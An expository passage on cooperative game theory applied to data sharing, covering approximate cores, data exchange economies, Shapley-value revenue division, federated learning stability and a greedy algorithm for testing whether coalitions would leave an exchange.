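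Similar results hold without transferable utility. *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies* (Shubik and Wooders, 1983) studies games in which the number of players of each type grows, merging separate coalitions never hurts, and the utility that players can get when each type is treated equally stays bounded. With enough players, there are utility levels that the players can together provide to all but a small fraction of themselves, and no coalition can give all its members more than ε above those levels. In the medicine example, the levels are 1/2 for everyone, and only one agent has to go without. The paper also proves that, for some sequence of ever larger games, nobody has to go without. In the example, the even-sized markets form such a sequence.

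Their result also covers economies with clubs, such as swimming pools whose members benefit from sharing the cost until the pool becomes crowded. These economies can have an empty core even if preferences are convex and people can split their time between clubs, so non-convexity alone does not explain the instability.

### Gains without transferable utility

Without payments, one member's gain cannot compensate another, so adding up the members' gains is meaningless and only the per-member version remains. In a data exchange, the outcome x specifies the fraction x_ij of agent i's dataset that agent j can use, and x_i is the bundle that agent i receives. Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, call x ε-core-stable if no coalition S has an exchange y among its members with u_i(y_i) > u_i(x_i) + ε for every member i. Song, Kulkarni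 and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, use the same definition with costs included in utility.

When utility is transferable, this is exactly the weak ε-core. A coalition S can give every member more than x_i + ε if and only if v(S) > Σ_{i∈S} x_i + ε|S|. When the inequality holds, it can give each member x_i + ε and split the remainder equally.

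The smallest ε for which a given outcome x is stable is

ε*(x) = max over deviations (S, y) of min over i in S of [u_i(y_i) − u_i(x_i)].

The minimum appears because a coalition needs all its members, so it leaves only if the member who gains least gains enough. The coalition chooses the exchange that maximizes this smallest gain. ε*(x) is never negative, because all the agents together could carry out x again, with zero gain for everyone. It is zero exactly when x is core-stable.

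In the economy with two As and two Bs, if each A gets 3 and each B gets 7, the only coalitions that can gain consist of both As and one B. Such a coalition can gain 1.14 in total, or 0.38 per member, so ε* = 0.38.

A large ε can stabilise poor outcomes as well as good ones. In the four-agent shoe economy with an empty core, where agents add up the values of their shoes, the three possible trades each have ε* = 1. If every member loses one unit of utility by leaving, whichever trade happens first will last. But not trading also has ε* = 1, even though each trade would raise every participant's utility by at least 1. An ε-core-stable outcome can leave an agent up to ε worse off than it would be alone, and can leave everybody with an unused chance to gain ε.

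### Units and ratios

The core depends only on how each agent ranks bundles, but ε* depends on the utility numbers assigned to those bundles. Replacing √(xy) with xy leaves the traders' core unchanged, but the allocation with utilities of 3 and 7 then has utilities of 9 and 49. The best departure for two As and a B now gives each of them about 3.01 extra utility instead of 0.38.

ε is meaningful only if a unit of utility means the same thing for everyone. If one hospital measures its utility as the accuracy of its model, from 0 to 1, and another measures it in euros, ε = 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy for the first and one cent for the second. Akrami and colleagues keep all utilities between 0 and 1, which helps, but ε can still be more than an agent could possibly gain. Suppose a hospital already reaches 0.90 with its own data and could reach 0.92 with everyone's. If ε is 0.05,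 no coalition that includes this hospital can object, because the hospital can gain at most 0.02.

Gains can also be measured as ratios. For β ≥ 1, an outcome x is β-stable if no coalition has an exchange in which u_i(y_i) > β u_i(x_i) for every member i. The smallest such β is the maximum, over all deviations, of the smallest ratio u_i(y_i)/u_i(x_i) among the coalition's members. If every utility is positive, this is the additive version applied to the logarithms of the utilities, with ε = log β. Rescaling an agent's utility doesn't change the ratios, so gains in accuracy and in euros can be compared. But adding 10 to an agent's utility, which has no effect in the additive version, makes all its gains proportionally smaller.

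The two versions can differ greatly when an agent's utility is close to zero. Each row below shows an outcome for two agents and their best deviation.

| Current utilities | Utilities after leaving | Smallest gain | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.125 |
| 0.01, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.001, 0.001 | 0.010, 0.010 | 0.009 | 10 |

The last outcome is the most stable by the additive measure and by far the least stable by the multiplicative one. In the middle row, which agent limits the coalition also depends on the measure. Agent 1 gains only 0.04, but this multiplies its utility by five, whereas agent 2 gains 0.10, which multiplies its utility by only 1.2.

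The ratio is not useful when utility is zero. If the original traders A and B do not trade, both have a utility of 0. The additive version gives ε* = 5, since they could swap 5 units each, but no β makes this outcome stable, however little they stand to gain. This matters for data exchange because an agent that receives nothing has zero utility unless its utility includes the value of its own data. If sharing lowers an agent's utility, that utility can be negative, and a ratio then makes no sense.

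When utilities stay away from these extremes, one can convert between the versions. If every agent's utility at x is at least m > 0, an ε-core-stable outcome is β-stable with β = 1 + ε/m, because every coalition has a member who gains at most ε by deviating, which is at most a fraction ε/m of that member's utility at x. If no utility at x exceeds 1, a β-stable outcome is ε-core-stable with ε = β − 1. For example, ε = 0.01 guarantees β = 1.02 if every utility is at least 0.5, but only β = 11 if the lowest utility is 0.001.

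### Limiting the size of coalitions

Large coalitions are harder to organise than small ones, so it may be reasonable to ignore the large ones. Song and colleagues call an exchange core-stable with respect to s if no coalition of at most s agents blocks it. This is individual rationality when s = 1 and ordinary core stability when s is the number of agents.

Small coalitions sometimes account for most of the narrowing of the core. In the economy with many copies of the traders A and B, the coalitions that narrow the core most have one more A than B, or the reverse. If coalitions can have at most three members, each A's utility t can be anything from 4.14 to 5.86, whether there are two copies or a hundred. With at most five members, the range is 4.49 to 5.51. The full core for a hundred copies is 4.99 to 5.01, but enforcing it requires a coalition of 199 traders. In an economy with a continuum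 of traders, a size limit makes no difference, according to the HET Website. Any blocking coalition there has a smaller version with the same mix of traders.

In other cases, a size limit excludes coalitions that could gain a lot. In the vote that requires 2m of the 3m players, every division that gives each player at least 0 is stable against coalitions of fewer than 2m players, since they can win nothing. But some coalition of 2m players can gain at least 1/3 per member. A size limit also doesn't guarantee that a stable outcome exists. Song and colleagues give a three-agent example with costly data sharing in which some single agent or pair can upset any given exchange.

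### From nearly stable to stable

Suppose that, for a fixed group of agents, there is a 1/k-core-stable outcome x^k for every positive integer k. If the set of feasible outcomes is closed and bounded, as it is for tables of fractions between 0 and 1, some subsequence of these outcomes converges to a feasible outcome x. If the utility functions are also continuous, x is exactly core-stable.

To see why, suppose a coalition S deviates with exchange y. For each k, some member i of S has u_i(y_i) ≤ u_i(x_i^k) + 1/k, because otherwise every member would gain more than 1/k. Since S is finite, some member satisfies this inequality for infinitely many k in the subsequence. Taking the limit over those k gives u_i(y_i) ≤ u_i(x_i) for that member, who therefore gains nothing from the deviation, so S does not block x. The same argument works for the multiplicative version if β approaches 1.

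Akrami and colleagues use this method to prove that exactly core-stable data exchanges exist. They first find approximately stable exchanges that satisfy a reciprocity condition. This condition equates continuous functions, so it still holds in the limit.

So if the core is empty, there must be some positive ε below which no outcome is ε-core-stable. Otherwise, outcomes that are ε-core-stable for ever smaller ε would have a limit in the core. In the majority game, this threshold is 1/6. The three-agent example of Song and colleagues has continuous payoffs and costs, so its threshold must also be positive.

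If the core is not empty, ε-core-stable outcomes approach it as ε shrinks to zero. Otherwise, a sequence of them would stay at least a fixed distance from the core yet converge to a core-stable outcome, which is impossible. This argument gives no rate of convergence. Where utilities are almost flat, an outcome can have a tiny ε* and still be far from every core outcome.

If utilities are not continuous, a limit of approximately core-stable exchanges may not be core-stable. Suppose two agents exchange data, and each one's utility is the fraction of the other's dataset that it receives, except that receiving the whole dataset gives a utility of 0, perhaps because it triggers a legal ban on using any of it. If both share a fraction 1 − 1/k, neither can gain as much as 1/k, so the exchange is 1/k-core-stable. But in the limit both share everything and get 0, so both would do better by sharing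 half. In fact no exchange is core-stable here, because for any exchange there is another in which both agents share almost everything and both do better.

The argument also requires a fixed set of agents. In the medicine example, the smallest ε tends to zero as the number of agents grows, but each value belongs to a different market. The core is non-empty with 100 agents, but adding one agent with one unit of medicine empties it, and it is also empty with a million and one agents.

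## Exchanging data instead of goods

Many hospitals and universities cannot sell their data for profit, but they can exchange it with each other to train better models. An agent that shares a dataset still has it afterwards, which changes most of the theory of exchange.

### The model

A data exchange economy has n agents, each of which owns a dataset. An exchange is a table of numbers x_ij between 0 and 1, where x_ij is the fraction of agent i's dataset that agent j can use. Row i lists what agent i gives. Column j lists what agent j receives, called agent j's bundle, x_j = (x_1j, …, x_nj), and agent j's utility u_j depends only on this bundle. Akrami and colleagues assume that u_j is continuous, that an empty bundle is worth 0, and that more data never lowers utility.

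An agent's utility measures how much the data it receives improves its own model. Agents can have very different tasks. *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing* (Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a retailer that wants sales data from other markets to predict its own trends, and a hospital system that models a disease with its own choice of variables. All the agents describe their tasks to a trusted server, which can train any agent's model on any bundle and measure the improvement. The server can therefore estimate u_j(x_j) for every exchange it considers.

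Agents can share data without handing over a copy. Most models are trained using gradients. A gradient lists how the model's error on some data would change if each parameter changed, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The server can train agent j's model on agent i's data and send agent j only the improved model. Alternatively, agent i can calculate the gradient of agent j's model on a fraction x_ij of its own data and share only the gradient.

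This protects privacy and also matters for stability. If agent 2 had a copy of agent 1's data, agents 2 and 3 could leave together and train on all three datasets. Without copies, a departing coalition has only its own members' data, as the definition of a deviation requires. However, everyone has to trust the server. Bhaskara and colleagues assume that it has accurate access to all datasets and tasks, and for most of their paper they ignore the possibility that agents misreport.

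### Diminishing returns

Suppose an agent wants to estimate an average, such as the usual delay on a road. It has one unit of data and receives D more units from others, all drawn independently from a population with variance σ². The mean of 1 + D units has variance σ²/(1 + D), so the extra data reduces the variance by σ²(1 − 1/(1 + D)). If σ² = 1, the agent's utility is

u = 1 − 1/(1 + D).

The first unit it receives adds 0.5, the second adds 0.167 and the tenth adds 0.009. The table below shows an exchange between three hospitals that have this utility function and each own one unit of data.

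| | To hospital 1 | To hospital 2 | To hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From hospital 1 | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| From hospital 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| From hospital 3 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Data received, D | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Utility | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.6 |

A fraction of 0.5 can mean half of the records or a 50% chance of getting all of them. With diminishing returns, half of the records is worth more. An agent that receives nothing else gets a utility of 0.333 from half a unit, but an average of 0.25 from a 50% chance of a whole unit. Bhaskara and colleagues use the random version, and justify it by assuming that the same agents trade many times, so that the random outcomes average out.

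The general form of diminishing returns is submodularity, which means that a dataset adds less to a large collection than to a smaller collection contained in it. This is reasonable when datasets overlap, as when two hospitals treat similar patients. Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, contrast submodularity with the opposite case, supermodularity, in which datasets are worth more together than separately. For example, tissue images and genetic markers from the same patients may predict a disease much better in combination.

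### What copying changes

In the table above, hospital 2 owns one unit of data and supplies two. The amount it gives to hospital 1 does not affect what it can give to hospital 3, so the bundles no longer have to add up to the endowments, as they do with ordinary goods. Economists call such goods non-rival. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti showed in 2020 that non-rivalry creates increasing returns when others can reuse data, as *Data for Inclusion* (2025) recounts. The averaging example shows why. If n agents each own one unit and share everything, each gets 1 − 1/n, for a total of n − 1. Two agents get 1 in total, four get 3 and eight get 7, so doubling the number of agents more than doubles the total. In the economy of traders A and B, doubling the number of traders only doubled the total, from 10 to 20.

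If there are no sharing costs and no rivalry, the full exchange is always core-stable. Every agent receives all the data, and more data never lowers utility, so no deviation can give anyone a better bundle. This holds even if utility is not concave and the data is indivisible. In the three-agent shoe economy, the core was empty because the agents wanted the same shoes. If shoes could be copied like files, all three agents could have their first choices and nobody would want to leave.

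Rather unequal exchanges can also be core-stable. In the hospital example, hospital 2 already receives everything, so it would not join a deviation. Hospitals 1 and 3 could give each other one unit each, for a utility of 0.5, but neither would gain. The exchange is therefore core-stable, even though hospital 3 could give hospital 1 its data without losing anything. With two agents, an exchange in which one shares everything and receives nothing is also core-stable, because the recipient cannot do better and the giver cannot gain alone. These exchanges are stable because a group blocks an exchange only if every member strictly gains by deviating. Both papers on data exchange therefore also require reciprocity, meaning that each agent gets as much utility as it contributes to others.

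The argument for the full exchange fails if sharing is costly, or if an agent loses when others gain. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026), for example, an agent's utility depends on how its accuracy ranks in the market. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) describes how sharing can weaken established firms' incentives to innovate through the loss of exclusivity.

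Market-clearing prices also do not work as usual for data. The price of a scarce good rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. But the owner of data could supply more copies than anyone wants at any positive price, so the price would fall to zero. Everyone would then take all the data, and nobody would earn anything by contributing.

The proof that competitive allocations are in the core also fails for data exchange. It relies on a coalition only being able to redistribute its own goods, so that its members' new bundles cannot cost more in total than their endowments. If the members can copy what they own, their new bundles can be worth far more than their endowments at any prices, so the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. Bhaskara and colleagues instead set one price for every unit of utility that one agent provides to another, so an agent without money must provide as much utility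 as it receives.

### Selling data

When agents can pay for data, utility is transferable, and a data market is a game in which each coalition S earns a total v(S). Suppose a dataset is worth 1 to a buyer, and two sellers each own an identical copy. A coalition earns 1 if it contains the buyer and at least one seller, and 0 otherwise.

In the core, the buyer and seller 1 together must get at least 1, which is the total available, so seller 2 gets 0. By the same argument, seller 1 also gets 0, and the buyer keeps the whole 1. If the buyer were paying seller 1 0.3, seller 2 could offer the same data for 0.2, and so on until the price reached zero.

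Suppose instead that the two datasets are different and the buyer needs both. Only the three agents together can earn anything, so every division that gives nobody less than 0 is in the core. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* give the general rule for games in which each coalition earns 0 or 1. A veto player is an agent that belongs to every coalition that earns 1. The core is empty if there is no veto player, and otherwise it consists of every way of dividing the 1 among the veto players. The buyer is the only veto player when the datasets are identical, but all three agents are veto players when the buyer needs both datasets.

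Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt (2005), in *The Asympotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game*, study a market for an ordinary good in which each buyer wants one unit, worth 1 to them and 0 to the sellers. The core price is 1 if there are more buyers than units and 0 if there are more units than buyers. If the numbers are equal, any price from 0 to 1 is in the core. If the sellers instead own identical datasets, they can't profit even when buyers outnumber them, because each seller can serve every buyer.

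| Buyers | Sellers | Core price, one unit of a good each | Core price, identical datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

When two or more sellers have identical data, all the buyers and any one seller can earn the full total without the other sellers, so each seller gets 0 however many buyers there are. A seller with a unique dataset can charge anything up to 1, but competition between buyers does not force the price up, because the seller can supply all of them.

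### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, selects one division for every game with transferable utility. Agent i's average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i.

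A buyer and two sellers of identical data can arrive in six orders. The buyer completes the sale in the four orders where it is not first. Each seller completes it in one order, when the buyer arrives first and that seller second. The Shapley value therefore gives the buyer 2/3 and each seller 1/6. If the buyer needs both datasets, the last to arrive always completes the sale, and each agent gets 1/3.

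The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole total, gives interchangeable agents equal shares, gives nothing to an agent that adds nothing to any group, and is additive. Additivity means that an agent's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each. For example, with two buyers and two sellers of identical data, each buyer's purchase is a separate game, so each buyer gets 2/3 and each seller gets 1/6 from each game, or 1/3 in total.

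Liggett and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to the core as a prediction for their market. With 1,000,000 sellers and 1,000,001 buyers, the core gives the sellers the whole gain, but adding two more sellers drops the price to zero. They find this jump preposterous, whereas the Shapley value changes gradually. But Shapley payments can be unstable. When two sellers hold identical data, the buyer and seller 1 together get 5/6, though they could earn 1 without seller 2.

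Overlap between datasets reduces what sellers can get by different amounts in the core and under the Shapley value. Suppose a buyer with one unit of its own data wants to estimate an average, and m sellers each offer one unit. The buyer gains m/(m + 1) from using all of their data. In the core, a seller can get at most what it adds to the other sellers' data, because otherwise the buyer and the other sellers would do better without it. This limit is 1/(m(m + 1)) per seller, or 1/(m + 1) in total, and because of diminishing returns, all the sellers can reach it at once. Under the Shapley value, the buyer gets the average of k/(k + 1) over k from 0 to m, where k is the number of sellers that arrive before it in a random order, and the sellers get the rest.

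| Sellers | Total gain | Most that sellers can get in the core | Sellers' total Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.271 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.193 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.042 |

The Shapley value is in the core with one or two sellers, but with three or more it pays sellers more than the core allows. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) reports results on real data that allow a similar calculation. It divides 10,000 records about adults' incomes among five sellers and trains a model to predict who has a high income. Removing one seller's records lowers the model's accuracy, averaged over the two income groups, by 0.74 to 1.61 percentage points, depending on the seller. The five losses add up to 6 points. If a buyer valued each point of accuracy equally, the core would limit the sellers' total payment to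 the value of 6 points, however accurate the model was.

The Shapley value can also be used without payments, to credit agents for the utility they give a recipient. In an example from Bhaskara and colleagues, several agents have identical data worth 0.5 to the recipient, and another has unique data that adds 0.5. If nine agents have the identical data, the Shapley value is 0.5 for the unique dataset and about 0.056 for each of the others. A rule that credits each dataset in proportion to what it is worth on its own would give all ten 0.1.

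### Dividing revenue among sellers

Marketplaces often collect the buyers' money first and then divide it among the sellers, so the buyers are not agents in the game. The core is then usually empty. For example, if either of two identical datasets would earn the whole revenue of 1, each seller can claim 1, but there is only 1 to divide. The least core, which minimises the largest shortfall of any coalition, gives each seller 1/2.

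Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, use the least core to pay the creators of web pages and other material that an AI system draws on for an answer. The value v(S) is what the answer would have been worth if the system had used only material from the creators in S. Nobody observes this value for most coalitions, so a language model or some other judge has to estimate it.

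A few wrong estimates can matter a great deal. Suppose there are 20 creators, and an answer succeeds only if it uses all of the first ten. The core is non-empty, because those ten can share all the revenue. If the judge wrongly rates the other ten as sufficient by themselves, it misjudges only about 0.1% of coalitions, but two separate groups can then each claim the whole revenue, and the smallest possible shortfall rises from 0 to 1/2. In tests on a web-search task, the method of Harris and colleagues approximated the least core with about a tenth as many language-model calls as the alternatives.

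A seller can also increase its Shapley value by duplicating its data. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers with identical data each receive half of a fixed payment. If seller A lists its dataset twice, it holds two of the three identical datasets, and its share rises to 2/3. A gains only because the game leaves out the buyer. With the buyer included, each of the three datasets has a Shapley value of 1/12, so A still gets 1/6 in total. Seller B's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and the buyer gets the difference.

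*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proposes putting less weight on some of the marginal contributions so that copying isn't profitable, although the payments may then add up to less than the revenue. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) addresses a related trick, where a copyright holder splits its works among shell companies to collect more royalties. Its modified rule kept the shares stable in a test with an image generator trained on four brands' logos.

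Sellers can also go unpaid because the marketplace never uses their data. If several sellers offer equally good datasets, a marketplace that maximises revenue may use only one and pay the other sellers nothing. Joseph, Song and Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, therefore guarantee each seller a minimum payment. Finding the highest revenue that meets these guarantees is NP-hard, even with one type of buyer and equal minimums. If datasets have diminishing returns, an efficient algorithm comes within a roughly logarithmic factor of both the best revenue and the minimum payments.

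Under the Shapley value, each seller's payment depends on how we define v, the function that assigns a value to each group of sellers. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) compares rules for paying publishers whose articles contribute to AI answers. One rule splits the payment equally and another pays the publishers that first reported the information, and both are Shapley values under different definitions of v.

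Experiments have not shown that either the core or the Shapley value is generally better at identifying valuable data. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) ranked data points by each method, removed the highest-ranked points in blocks of 5%, and retrained the models. On some datasets, performance depended more on the points ranked highest by the least core, while on another, with 33,000 data points, it depended more on those ranked highest by the Shapley value. The paper suggests reading core payments as the prices that keep data providers willing to supply their data, something the Shapley value is not designed to guarantee.

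### One shared model

In data exchange, each agent trains a private model for its own task. In federated learning, the agents usually train one model together without pooling their data, for example by averaging the parameters each learned locally. More data can make an agent worse off there, because the shared model has to fit all the agents.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, study when agents would join such a group. Each agent wants to estimate the mean of its own population. Its samples are noisy, with an average variance of μ_e, and the true means differ between agents with a variance of σ². If M agents with n samples each average their estimates, the expected squared error for each of them is

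σ² + (μ_e/n − σ²)/M.

An agent working alone has an error of μ_e/n. If n is less than μ_e/σ², a larger group always reduces the error, so the only core-stable arrangement is for everyone to work together. If n is greater, the only core-stable arrangement is for everyone to work alone.

When agents have different amounts of data, some may group together while others stay out. In the following example, μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1. Agents a and b have 5 samples each, and agent c has 25.

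| Groups | Error of a | Error of b | Error of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c alone | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| a with b, c alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| b with c, a alone | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The only core-stable arrangement pairs a with b and leaves c to work alone. Agent c would prefer to work with just one of the others, but a and b do better with each other. When there are more agents, in two sizes, there is always an arrangement that no single agent can improve on by moving to a group that would accept it, but some coalition may still be able to break it up.

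Letting agents customise the shared model makes cooperation more stable. Suppose three agents have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. If each agent can mix the shared model with its own in any proportion, the three small agents have an error of 0.280 with the large agent and 0.278 without it, so they leave. If each agent can instead choose a separate weight for every other agent's model, the small agents' error with the large agent falls to 0.269 and everyone stays. An agent can give zero weight to any model that doesn't help, so no agent loses by having more partners, and the full exchange is therefore core-stable.

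If everyone has to use the same model, a different definition of the core is possible. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, let a coalition S propose any model θ′ as an alternative to the shared model θ, but scale down its utility in proportion to the coalition's size. The coalition blocks θ if

(|S|/n) · u_i(θ′) ≥ u_i(θ) for every member i,

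with strict inequality for at least one. Four agents out of ten can therefore block only with a model that is at least 2.5 times as good for each of them. Without the scaling, a single agent could block any model except its own favourite. With it, a core-stable model gives each agent at least 1/n of the highest utility that any model could give it. For the set of all agents the factor is 1, so a core-stable model is also Pareto efficient.

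Chaudhury and colleagues prove that a core-stable model exists if the utility functions are continuous and the models that maximise any positively weighted sum of utilities form a convex set. They look for a model θ that maximises the sum of the ratios u_i(d)/u_i(θ) over all models d. The maximum is then n, because each ratio is 1 at d = θ. If a coalition S could block with θ′, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be larger. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than the maximum, so no coalition can block θ. When the utilities are concave, maximising their product finds a core-stable model, and the CoreFed training method does this using only gradients from the agents.

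The definition depends on how one measures utility. Chaudhury and colleagues define utility as M minus the agent's error, where M is a constant above the worst possible error. If a coalition's model reduces a member's error from 0.4 to 0.1, that member's utility quadruples when M is 0.5 but rises by only 19% when M is 2. A larger M therefore makes every shared model look more stable.

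## How to test whether a coalition would leave

Testing an exchange x for stability means taking one coalition at a time and working out the best its members could do without everybody else. The steps follow from the definition of blocking:

1. Choose a coalition S.
2. Set all data from agents outside S to zero.
3. Find the exchange among the members of S that makes the smallest gain of any member as large as possible, where member i's gain is its new utility minus u_i(x_i).
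4. If that smallest gain is more than ε, x is not ε-core-stable. Otherwise, go on to the next coalition.

The second step is usually what keeps a coalition from leaving. If a hospital now trains on data from nine others and wants to leave with two of them, it has to do better with those two datasets than it does with all nine.

The third step can be difficult, because members may want different things from each other. It becomes trivial when sharing is free and more data never lowers anyone's utility. The members should then share everything with each other, since any other exchange among them gives each member part of what it would get from full sharing. Let u_i(S) be agent i's utility when it has all the data of the other members of S and nothing from anyone else. Its gain from leaving with S is

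g_i(S) = u_i(S) − u_i(x_i),

and S blocks x exactly when this is positive for every member.

This shortcut assumes, as Akrami and colleagues do, that a departing coalition can share however it likes. Bhaskara and colleagues hold the coalition to the same reciprocity rule as everyone else, which full sharing might break. The shortcut can also fail if sharing is costly or if members compete with each other. If each agent cares only about its own bundle, what the outsiders do after S leaves makes no difference. *Stable Sets for Exchange Economies with Interdependent Preferences* (Graziano, Meo and Yannelis, 2016) points out that optimistic and pessimistic guesses about the outsiders' reaction then lead to the same notion of blocking.

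### Removing agents one at a time

Even with the shortcut, 20 agents can form more than a million coalitions, but checking 20 of them is enough. The procedure starts with all the agents, calculates each one's gain from full sharing within the group, and records the smallest gain. It then removes the agent with the smallest gain and repeats with the remaining agents until nobody is left. The largest recorded value is ε*(x), the smallest ε for which x is ε-core-stable.

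Suppose four hospitals, A, B, C and D, each own one unit of data and have the mean-estimation utility 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x is the amount of data received. D receives all 3 units from the other hospitals, so its utility is 0.75. C receives 1.5 units, A receives 0.25 and B receives nothing, so their utilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

| Group | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | Gain of D | Recorded | Removed |
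|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | D |
| A, B, C | 0.467 | 0.667 | 0.067 | – | 0.067 | C |
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.3 | A |
| B | – | 0 | – | – | 0 | B |

The largest recorded value is 0.3, for the coalition of A and B, so this exchange is ε-core-stable only if ε is at least 0.3. A and B would each gain more in a larger group, but they would have to persuade C or D, who have little or nothing to gain.

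The procedure works because an agent never gains less when others join its group. Let S be a coalition whose smallest gain is as large as possible, and call that gain m. Let i be the first member of S that the procedure removes, and let R be the group just before that removal. All of S is still in R, so g_i(R) ≥ g_i(S) ≥ m. The procedure removed i because i had the smallest gain in R, so it recorded g_i(R), which is at least m. Every recorded value is the smallest gain of some coalition, so none can be more than m. The largest recorded value is therefore exactly m. The argument holds however the procedure breaks ties for the smallest gain.

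With 20 agents, the procedure computes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 gains, while checking every member of every coalition would require more than ten million. This difference matters because computing each gain may require training a model. The same procedure works for the multiplicative version of stability with the ratios u_i(S)/u_i(x_i) in place of the gains, provided every agent's present utility is positive.

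A variant tests a single value of ε. It repeatedly removes everyone whose gain is at most ε and recalculates the gains of those who remain, until nobody else has to be removed. If anyone is left, they form the largest coalition whose members would all gain more than ε. This coalition is unique because if two coalitions can each give every member more than ε, so can their union. This property is much like the gains-from-trade condition that Echenique and colleagues had to assume for indivisible goods, but here free copying guarantees it.

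The method is older than the study of data exchange. Maximising an arbitrary function of subsets is NP-hard, but *Correspondence Between Two Antimatroid Algorithmic Characterizations* describes how a greedy algorithm of this kind can maximise any function defined as the minimum of a "monotone linkage function". An agent's gain is a monotone linkage function, since it can only fall as others leave. *Parallel Quasi-concave set optimization* (2021) traces the definition to work by Mullat in 1976.

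### Three hospitals

Three hospitals, A, B and C, have one unit of data each and the same utility function. A and B swap their data and C takes no part, so the utilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If all three shared everything, each would receive 2 units and reach a utility of 2/3.

| Coalition | Utility after full sharing | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
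| A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| A, C | 1/2 | 0 | – | 1/2 | 0 |
| B, C | 1/2 | – | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A or B alone | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | – | −1/2 |
| C alone | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The exchange is therefore stable only if ε is at least 1/6. The removal procedure gives this threshold because it records 1/6 for the group of all three and then 0 twice. C has far more to gain than the others, but it needs A or B as a partner, and each of them already has a partner with equally good data.

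Suppose C now gives all its data to A and B and still receives nothing. A and B each have 2 units and a utility of 2/3, the most they could get, so neither would join a deviation. C would still have a utility of 0 on its own. The exchange is therefore core-stable, even though C gets nothing for supplying half of the data that A and B receive.

By giving its data to A and B, C loses the only threat that could have helped it. Before that, C could offer them its data, and all three had a reason to replace the exchange. If C gives each of them a fraction c of its data for free, ε* is (1 − c)/(3(2 + c)), which falls from 0.167 at c = 0 to 0.067 at c = 0.5 and 0.011 at c = 0.9.

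### Exchanges without cycles

Akrami and colleagues give a condition for stability that can be checked without calculating any gains. It uses a graph with an arrow from agent i to agent j whenever i withholds some of its data from j (x_ij < 1). If the graph has no cycle, the exchange is core-stable.

In any coalition S, some member s has no arrow pointing to it from another member. Otherwise, one could keep following arrows backwards within S and, since S is finite, eventually complete a cycle. So every other member of S already gives s all its data. If s left with S, it would gain no data and lose whatever it receives from outsiders. It has no reason to leave, so S does not block the exchange. The proof resembles the one for top trading cycles, where the coalition member who leaves the algorithm in the earliest round already has a house at least as good as any the coalition could offer.

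When A and B swap and C takes no part, arrows run in both directions between C and each of the others, forming cycles. After C's gift, the only arrows are from A to C and from B to C, so no cycles remain.

If an exchange has no cycles, one can rank the agents so that each withholds data only from agents below it. The most unequal case is a strict hierarchy, in which each agent gives everything to the agents above it and nothing to those below. Four hospitals in this hierarchy receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 units from top to bottom, for utilities of 0.75, 0.667, 0.5 and 0. The exchange is core-stable for every ordering of the hospitals, so there are 24 such exchanges.

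In the test for approximate stability, an agent can withhold a little data without creating an arrow. Let α(ε) be the largest fraction of another agent's dataset that an agent holding all of it can lose while its utility falls by at most ε/n, whatever other data it has. The graph has an arrow from i to j only if x_ij < 1 − α(ε). If the graph has no cycle, the exchange is ε-core-stable.

The proof again uses a member s of the departing coalition S that has no arrow pointing to it from other members. In x, each of the other members gives s at least a fraction 1 − α(ε) of its data. Full sharing within S would give s a larger or equal bundle from these members. Reducing their contributions to that bundle by α(ε), one at a time, lowers the utility of s by at most ε/n each time, and by less than ε in total because there are fewer than n of them. The reduced bundle contains no more than s already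 has in x, so leaving can raise the utility of s by at most ε.

For the three hospitals, the loss from removing a fraction a of a dataset is largest when the recipient has no other data, where it equals a/(2(2 − a)). Setting this equal to ε/3 gives α(ε) = 4ε/(3 + 2ε). If C gives A and B 90% of its data and receives nothing in return, the cycles disappear when α(ε) reaches 0.1, at ε = 0.079. The removal procedure shows that the exchange is already stable at ε = 0.011. The arrows give a looser bound because α(ε) assumes the worst possible bundle for every agent.

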